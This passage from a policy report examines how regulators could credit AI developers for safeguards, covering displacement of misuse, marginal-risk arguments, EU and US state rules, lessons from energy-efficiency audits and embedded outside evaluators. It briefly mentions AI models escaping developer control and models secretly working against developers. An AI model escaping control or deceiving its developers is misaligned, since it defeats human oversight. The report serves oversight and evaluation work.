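### How much harm moves elsewhere

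The third step depends on displacement, the harm that moves to another product instead of disappearing. Suppose a developer's filter turns away 100 people who want to carry out an attack. Of these, 10 would succeed with the developer's model and 2 would succeed without any model.

| What the 100 people do | Successful attacks | Attacks the filter prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Use the developer's model, with no filter | 10 | – |
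| Give up on AI | 2 | 8 |
| Half switch to an equally good unfiltered model | 6 | 4 |
| All switch to a weaker unfiltered model, with which 6 percent succeed | 6 | 4 |
| All switch to an equally good unfiltered model | 10 | 0 |

Displacement is complete only in the last row. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that make it more likely. Attackers must know that the other model exists and can help them. They must be able to switch easily, which may be hard if the alternative is an open model they have to install and run themselves. And using both models together must be no more useful than using one. If the two have different strengths, removing a filter from the second could help attackers who already have the first.

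The filter's log would show 100 people refused in each of the last four rows. To estimate displacement, a regulator would need evidence about what those people did next, which the developer usually can't see. The regulator could test whether other models answer the same requests, but this would show only what help was available, not how many people found it.

A safeguard can still be valuable when displacement is complete. Suppose two companies offer equally good models and neither has a filter. If the first company adds one, all 100 people move to the second and the filter prevents no attacks. If the second company then adds one too, the two filters together prevent eight attacks. Measuring the filters one at a time credits the second with all eight, although neither would have worked alone. Each company could have refused to go first by arguing that its own filter would be useless.

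The courts have dealt with a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable for failing to protect the worker. An AI company that weakens its safeguards may be in a particularly poor legal position, because it acknowledged that it foresaw the harm when it introduced them.

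### Accidents grow with the number of users

The argument about displacement assumes that people are looking for a way to do harm. Someone who receives dangerous medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for it, and would not have searched for a worse chatbot if the first had given a good answer.

Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each. The first has strong safeguards and harms 10 people per million users a year, while the second has weak safeguards and harms 50. If the first company lowers its safeguards to match the second, its yearly total rises from 1,000 people to 5,000, and the combined total rises from 6,000 to 10,000. The first company could have avoided all 4,000 additional cases by keeping its safeguards, even though its competitor's were weaker.

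Safeguards against accidents can also displace some risk. If a safeguard makes a chatbot so cautious that people switch to a more dangerous competitor, part of the benefit is lost. The size of that loss depends on how many users leave, so a developer claiming credit for fewer accidents could often ignore displacement unless it was losing users. A developer claiming credit for less misuse could not ignore it, because a determined attacker has to find only one unprotected model.

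Loss of control is more like an accident than like misuse. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second model with an independent 1 percent chance raises the chance that at least one will escape to 1.99 percent. Several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

When each model is much more dangerous, a developer's marginal risk can be a small fraction of the total. In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggests that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only 3 to 10 times lower than the total. The post's author disagrees. If three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two of them would create a 96 percent risk, and the third would raise it to 99.2 percent. The third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points,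 31 times less than the total. This small marginal risk is hardly a reason to let the third developer continue, since it results from the other two already being so dangerous.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues also worry about what happens when many companies use competitors as their baseline, even if each one measures correctly. One careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards at the same time. Safeguards could also decline gradually, with each company making a change too small to matter by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that total risk could rise unnoticed if baselines keep shifting. Traditional safety management avoids this by assessing the risk that remains after safeguards, regardless of what competitors do.

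A company could reduce these dangers by limiting how often it makes such adjustments or by letting them expire. It could also keep certain safeguards whatever its competitors do, as Anthropic says it will with its weapons filters. But no single company can monitor the total, so someone outside the industry would have to.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs it must define an acceptable level of risk in advance, and may release a model only if the risks meet that standard with a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the safeguards, including the possibility that people will get around them. If the decision to release a model depends on a safeguard,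 the company must also test how well that safeguard works.

This is closer to a limit on residual risk than to a reward for reducing risk. But each company proposes its own criteria, which have often been vague. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies on whether they defined acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, all of them received less than 25 percent.

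The code permits comparisons with other models in two places. A company doesn't have to follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the less capable model. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether a company may use a competitor's model to justify weaker protection against other dangers.

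The second comparison is with a "safe reference model". If a new model is similarly safe or safer, the company can skip the otherwise required independent external evaluation. The company must have enough information about the reference model's abilities and safeguards, and no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. These conditions avoid much of the verification problem in the competitor clauses, since a company usually has enough information only about its own models. They also prevent a company from citing a competitor's dangerous model to avoid evaluation. The exemption is a form of credit, but a company earns it by showing that its model is similar to a safe one rather than that a safeguard reduced harm.

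### State laws and legal protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, reviews whether its safeguards are adequate and uses outside parties to assess how effective those safeguards are. The law doesn't set a minimum effectiveness, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. This prohibition could apply to a claim that inflates the percentage by which a company reduced risk.

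The law's definition of catastrophic risk contains its own baseline. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general AI model that underlies chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that information was already available. California has in effect chosen a pre-AI baseline, but only for risks from information, and companies still choose their own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous.

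New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law is much closer to California's and relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. The United States has only a voluntary federal framework, which cannot require developers to measure what their safeguards achieve.

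None of these rules requires a developer to show a measured reduction in real-world harm or gives credit for one. Even the EU code, which is the most demanding about testing, doesn't require a company to estimate how many incidents a safeguard prevented or check whether the people it stopped went elsewhere. The rules also don't require anything like additionality, so a safeguard counts the same whether or not the law caused the company to adopt it. That is reasonable for rules about whether a model is safe enough to release.

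Legal protection would come closer to credit. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate in its defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The protection would have depended on meeting the certifier's standards, not on a measured reduction in harm. Two certified companies could therefore have had the same defence even if one company's safeguards prevented 90 percent of injuries and the other's prevented 10 percent. Competition between certifiers could also have weakened the standards, because developers would have had a reason to choose the least demanding certifier.

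## What the cases share and how a regulator could assign credit

None of the AI laws described so far gives a developer credit for a measured reduction in harm, so a regulator that wanted to would have to design its own procedure. The energy programmes and AI claims in the earlier sections show which mistakes to plan for. The table compares these cases, using the best check available for each.

| Case | Claim | Baseline | Who held the data | Who checked | Checked result | What depended on it |
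|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California utilities | 151% of the electricity goals | Preset values per item | The utilities | Contractors working for the regulator's staff | 62% of the goals | Bonuses, in the end $211.9 million |
| Michigan weatherization | 56 MMBtu saved per home each year | Computer model of the unimproved house | Gas and electricity suppliers | University economists | 17 MMBtu | Which work a federal programme paid for |
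| Mexican refrigerators | 481 kWh saved per home each year | Forecast for the old appliance | Electricity supplier | University economists | 134 kWh | The case for the subsidies |
| American Efficient | 20,750 MW of capacity | The company's own estimate | The company and retailers | FERC | No savings caused (the company disputes this) | About $500 million |
| Tesla Autosteer | Almost 40% fewer crashes | The same cars before the update | Tesla and NHTSA | Quality Control Systems Corp. | No reliable reduction | Tesla's public defence of Autopilot |
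| Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes | Human drivers in the same areas | Waymo and public agencies | An insurers' research group | 81%, over fewer miles | Public trust |
| Anthropic's weapons filters | 95% fewer successful prompts | The same model without filters | Anthropic | Anthropic and testers it paid | Some testers got through; effect on attacks unknown | The safety argument for releasing models |
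| OpenAI's mental health update | 65–80% fewer bad responses | The previous version | OpenAI | Clinicians OpenAI recruited | 39–52% fewer than an older model | A public claim |
| Competitor clauses | The model adds little risk | Competitors' models | Each company, for its own models | No set procedure | None | Permission to weaken safeguards |

Only Waymo's figure stayed almost unchanged after an outside check. But a regulator can't use the shortfalls in the other cases as a standard discount, because auditors, litigants and economists are drawn to claims that look wrong. Contractors on US federal building projects reported 108 percent of the savings they guaranteed, although they produced those figures themselves.

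### Errors that recur

The two halves of a calculation often covered different things. NHTSA counted crashes by cars whose earlier mileage it didn't know, and California's utilities claimed savings for lamps that customers had left in cupboards. Anthropic's tests covered conversations that passed through its filters, but 133 million contractor exchanges never passed through them. An auditor can look for this kind of error fairly easily by checking which cars, lamps or conversations each half of the calculation includes.

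Baselines also went out of date. California kept using assumptions from a time when fewer people bought efficient lamps, and PJM kept paying for efficiency after its demand forecast began to include it. The competitor clauses have the opposite problem, because their baseline can change with every release.

Several claims cited blocked prompts or better replies without showing that these had prevented attacks or suicides. The Michigan prediction didn't measure the final outcome either, but the researchers there could use energy bills to find out what had happened.

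Self-interest made some of these errors worse, but it doesn't explain all of them. The World Bank wasn't a company selling savings, yet its forecast for Mexico's refrigerators was still more than three times too high. Even if every developer were honest, a regulator would need to compare predictions with results. It would also need to do so before an overpaid company goes bankrupt, as American Efficient did.

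### Where AI differs from energy

No meter records harm from AI, and a developer's log contains only what its detectors find. Random assignment still works if someone other than the developer counts the outcomes. Suppose a chatbot warns a random half of its 2 million users about likely scams, and banks later record 400 thefts from that half and 500 from the other. That is a 20 percent reduction, measured without relying on the developer's detectors.

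This won't work for catastrophes. If one would happen every 50 years on average without a safeguard, 98 percent of years would pass without a catastrophe anyway. It would take about 150 such years in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 50. A regulator can still break the risk into steps and test some of them, as Clymer and colleagues do in their safety case. It can also count milder events of the same kind, as Waymo does with minor crashes. For misuse, though, a filter that stops careless people may do little against experts, so a fall in mild cases is weak evidence about severe ones.

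Fixed credits and some randomised trials work badly for safeguards against misuse, because people try to get past filters. A blocked attacker can open a second account, which may land in the trial's unfiltered group, or copy a method from someone else. It is more useful to have skilled testers keep attacking the filter, with tools at least as good as real attackers', and to record how long they take to get past it and how quickly the developer fixes each weakness.

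Energy evaluations are also slow. California's final evaluation appeared 19 months after the programmes ended, while OpenAI replaced the model behind its mental health claim within six weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Automated tests can keep up if the developer reruns them on every version. Direct comparison is also easier in AI than in energy, because a developer can give two versions of a model the same conversations on the same day, whereas a builder can't put the old walls back to see how much energy the house would have used in the same winter.

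Secrecy is harder to deal with. While an energy evaluator can publish how many hours a day people use their lamps without making the lamps less effective, publishing how a weapons filter fails would help people defeat it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites this risk, along with the commercial value of information about computing power and training, as a reason for showing some evidence to outside evaluators but not to the public.

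Confidential audits can work under these conditions, but the kind of public reanalysis that exposed the Autosteer error often can't. A regulator could limit this loss by requiring developers that want credit to publish the number of conversations, the failure rate and the choice of baseline. These details rarely help an attacker, unlike a working attack method, which needs protection.

### From a claim to a credit

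Before a release, the regulator and the developer would agree in writing on the baseline, the harm to count, the users and period to include, and how to treat missing data. Otherwise, the developer could later pick whichever comparison looked best. If ten unrelated measures each have a 5 percent chance of seeming to improve by luck, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will.

Agreeing on assumptions in advance doesn't prevent disputes. California's newer bonus scheme uses approved assumptions for some products, but Orvis notes that the commission's staff had warned in 2009 that relying on such values "simply moves the disputes to the front end". Between 35 and 55 percent of each utility's portfolio also had no approved values, partly because new technology arrived faster than anyone could study it. AI safeguards change even faster, so a regulator should expect to assess most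 of them individually.

An evaluator would then need access to the underlying records, because totals can hide missing data. But each extra person who can read users' conversations or learn a filter's weak points raises the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

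Next, the evaluator would repeat the developer's test with attackers or conversations that the developer didn't choose. If the harm isn't severe, the evaluator could also ask the developer to switch the safeguard off for a small random group of users. These checks would cost money. California authorised $163 million for evaluation in 2006–2008, or 7.6 percent of spending on the programmes, compared with a US average of about 3 percent, according to Orvis. The work also took up so much staff time that the commission's staff called it a diversion.

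Spending this much on every safeguard would be wasteful. A regulator could offer a small fixed credit for minor safeguards and a larger credit to developers that accept a full evaluation. Orvis recommends a similar difference in rates for utilities, because a company that relies on preset values takes less risk. The developer could pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire the evaluator.

The evaluation will produce a range, and the regulator has to decide how cautious to be. Suppose the best estimate is that a safeguard prevents 12 harms a year, with a standard error of 6. A regulator that subtracts one standard error would credit 6. If the developer collects four times as much data and the estimate stays at 12, the standard error falls to 3 and the credit rises to 9. The rule rewards good measurement, but it also favours companies with many users, because a small company with an excellent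 safeguard might never collect enough data to earn much credit. For catastrophic misuse, the range will usually be so wide that a cautious regulator credits nothing.

Even after this discount, the regulator should grant only part of the credit at first. California held back about a third of its early payments, which was too little because the claims overstated the savings by so much. It would be safer to base the initial credit on a fraction of the regulator's own cautious estimate than on a fraction of the developer's claim. The credit should also take a form that the regulator can withdraw, such as less frequent audits.

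Once the safeguard has been in use for a few months, data from real users can replace much of the test evidence. Corrections should be able to raise the credit as well as lower it. If new evidence can only cost a developer money, as it nearly did for Edison in California, the developer will avoid collecting any. Corrections make planning harder for companies, so the regulator could limit them to fixed dates unless somebody finds a serious failure.

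Finally, the credit should expire. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A filter's credit could end when the developer releases a new model, when someone publishes a way to evade the filter, or when the filter's coverage of users changes. A developer might then delay a better model to keep its credit for the old one. A regulator could prevent this by extending the credit for a few weeks if the new model does at least as well on the same automated tests.

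### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a product would cause 100 harms a year without a safeguard, and its developer says the safeguard will prevent 90 of them. A regulator offers the developer rewards for each harm prevented, including permission to release the product more widely.

| Step | Calculation | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 100 × 90% | 90 |
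| Half of the claimed reduction is realized in use | 90 × 0.5 | 45 |
| 40% of that moves to other products | 45 × 0.6 | 27 |
| A third would have happened without the reward | 27 × 2/3 | 18 |
| Wider release adds 6 harms | 18 − 6 | 12 |

The regulator credits the developer with preventing 12 harms, or 13 percent of the claim, although no single step removes more than half of what was left. Each step needs its own evidence. The realization rate could come from a trial among real users. Displacement could be estimated by testing whether other products answer the same requests and studying where people go instead. The developer's old budgets and what its competitors usually do suggest what it would have done anyway. Its release plans show how much of the growth depends on the reward.

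The evaluator also has to avoid deducting displacement twice. If the 50 percent comes from a count of all such harm in society, not just harm involving this product, it already includes displacement, and the regulator should skip the third row.

The result changes a great deal with the two inputs that are probably hardest to measure. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Share of the claim realized in use | 20% displaced | 40% displaced | 80% displaced |
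|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 50% | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 3 |

Halving the realization rate from 50 to 25 percent cuts the credit by three-quarters, from 12 to 3, because the 6 harms from wider release stay the same. Fixed programme costs had a similar effect on California's bonuses. In the top right corner the credit is negative because the wider release did more damage than the safeguard prevented, so the reward would have increased harm.

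A decision about the wider release depends on how much harm remains, so the regulator leaves out the free-ridership step. The safeguard prevents a net 27 harms, so 73 would remain without the wider release and 79 with it. Of those 79, 61 would involve the developer's own product and 18 would involve products that people had switched to. The regulator can weigh the 6 extra harms against the benefits to new users. If it used the reward calculation's figure of 18 prevented harms instead of 27, it would overstate the remaining harm by 9.

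### Judging outcomes without crediting safeguards

A regulator could avoid much of this work by setting a limit on the harm that remains. It would not have to ask why a developer added a safeguard, or what the developer would have done without a reward, but it would still have to know how well the safeguard works. In the example, the developer's claim implies that its product will cause 10 harms a year before any wider release, while the regulator's estimate is 55. With a limit of 50, the product would pass only if the regulator accepted the developer's figure. A limit also gives a developer no reason to reduce harm further once it has met the limit, for example from 49 harms a year to 20.

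Another option is to reward total outcomes, which Orvis thinks is the best approach for energy. A regulator would set a target for a total such as electricity use per customer, adjust it for things like the weather and the economy, and stop estimating the savings from each lamp. The total measures what the utility achieved less precisely, but the adjustments use public data that people seldom dispute.

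This could work for AI where accidents are common and someone other than the developer records them, as with taxi crashes. It would work less well for chatbots. If the regulator relied on the developer's own count of harmful conversations, the developer could improve its score by searching for them less thoroughly. A chatbot popular with teenagers would also need a different adjustment from one used by accountants, and no public record tracks users' vulnerability the way temperature records track the weather. The number of catastrophes is zero nearly every year, including the year before one happens, so a count of zero would not show that the risk is low.

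A regulator could use both methods. A limit on remaining harm seems better suited to deciding whether a product is safe enough to release, particularly when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. Credit makes more sense as a reward for reducing frequent harms that outsiders can count, where the regulator can correct a mistake later.

### Who should do the measuring

The most likely candidates are the outside evaluators who have recently begun working inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave equipment, office space and access to internal tools to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain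 sensitive information.

METR had worked under weaker terms when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they saw only the report and that Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing.

A larger METR project examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR accepted no payment for the project, which included about fifteen staff interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year's work for one person. A regulator that wanted 100 such checks a year would need more than 50 full-time evaluators, and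 few people have the skills.

The access did allow METR to reach its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, though. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic declined to give the unredacted report to a British parliamentary committee that asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, told the committee that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed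 up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A regulator that grants credit would need a legal right to see such evidence, even if it kept the evidence secret.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish which requests OpenAI refused.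 A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and welcomes the choice of evaluators, but argues that OpenAI has not kept its chief executive's September promise of employee-level access.

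In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

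Access to a developer's messages and staff would be very important for estimating free-ridership, just as an internal email was important in the case against American Efficient. An evaluator who sees only models and test results is unlikely to learn whether the developer had decided to add a safeguard before anyone offered a reward.

The current projects also mostly examine how models behave during training and inside the company, and none is designed to count the harm that a safeguard prevents among the public. Some of their methods would still be useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. A developer seeking credit could state, for example, that its filter covers all users and stops 90 percent of one kind of request, and the evaluator could look for exceptions. Apollo Research's *Embedded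 Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test of the finished model can't show whether monitoring covers every place the company uses the model. Anthropic's contractor conversations were one such gap in monitoring.

Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has partly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about revocation is harder to answer, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has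 a reason to soften the report.

Paying evaluators creates similar problems. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In California, the choice of contractor affected the savings found, so it matters who chooses the evaluator. If the regulator chose the evaluator and paid it from the developers' fund, a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

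Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors. Some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from the proposal, though it would also subject these organizations to stricter rules.

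Their paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far outsiders can trust an audit:

- At Level 1, the best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues consider it a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
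- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A regulator could tie the maximum credit to the audit level, for example by crediting at most a quarter of the estimated reduction after a Level 1 audit and half after a Level 2 audit. That would give developers a reason to open their records. The regulator would have to set the percentages by judgement and check that it had not already discounted for the same doubts. The levels measure only how far an audit can be trusted, so a Level 2 audit could confirm that a filter stops 90 percent of test prompts without establishing how many attacks it prevents.
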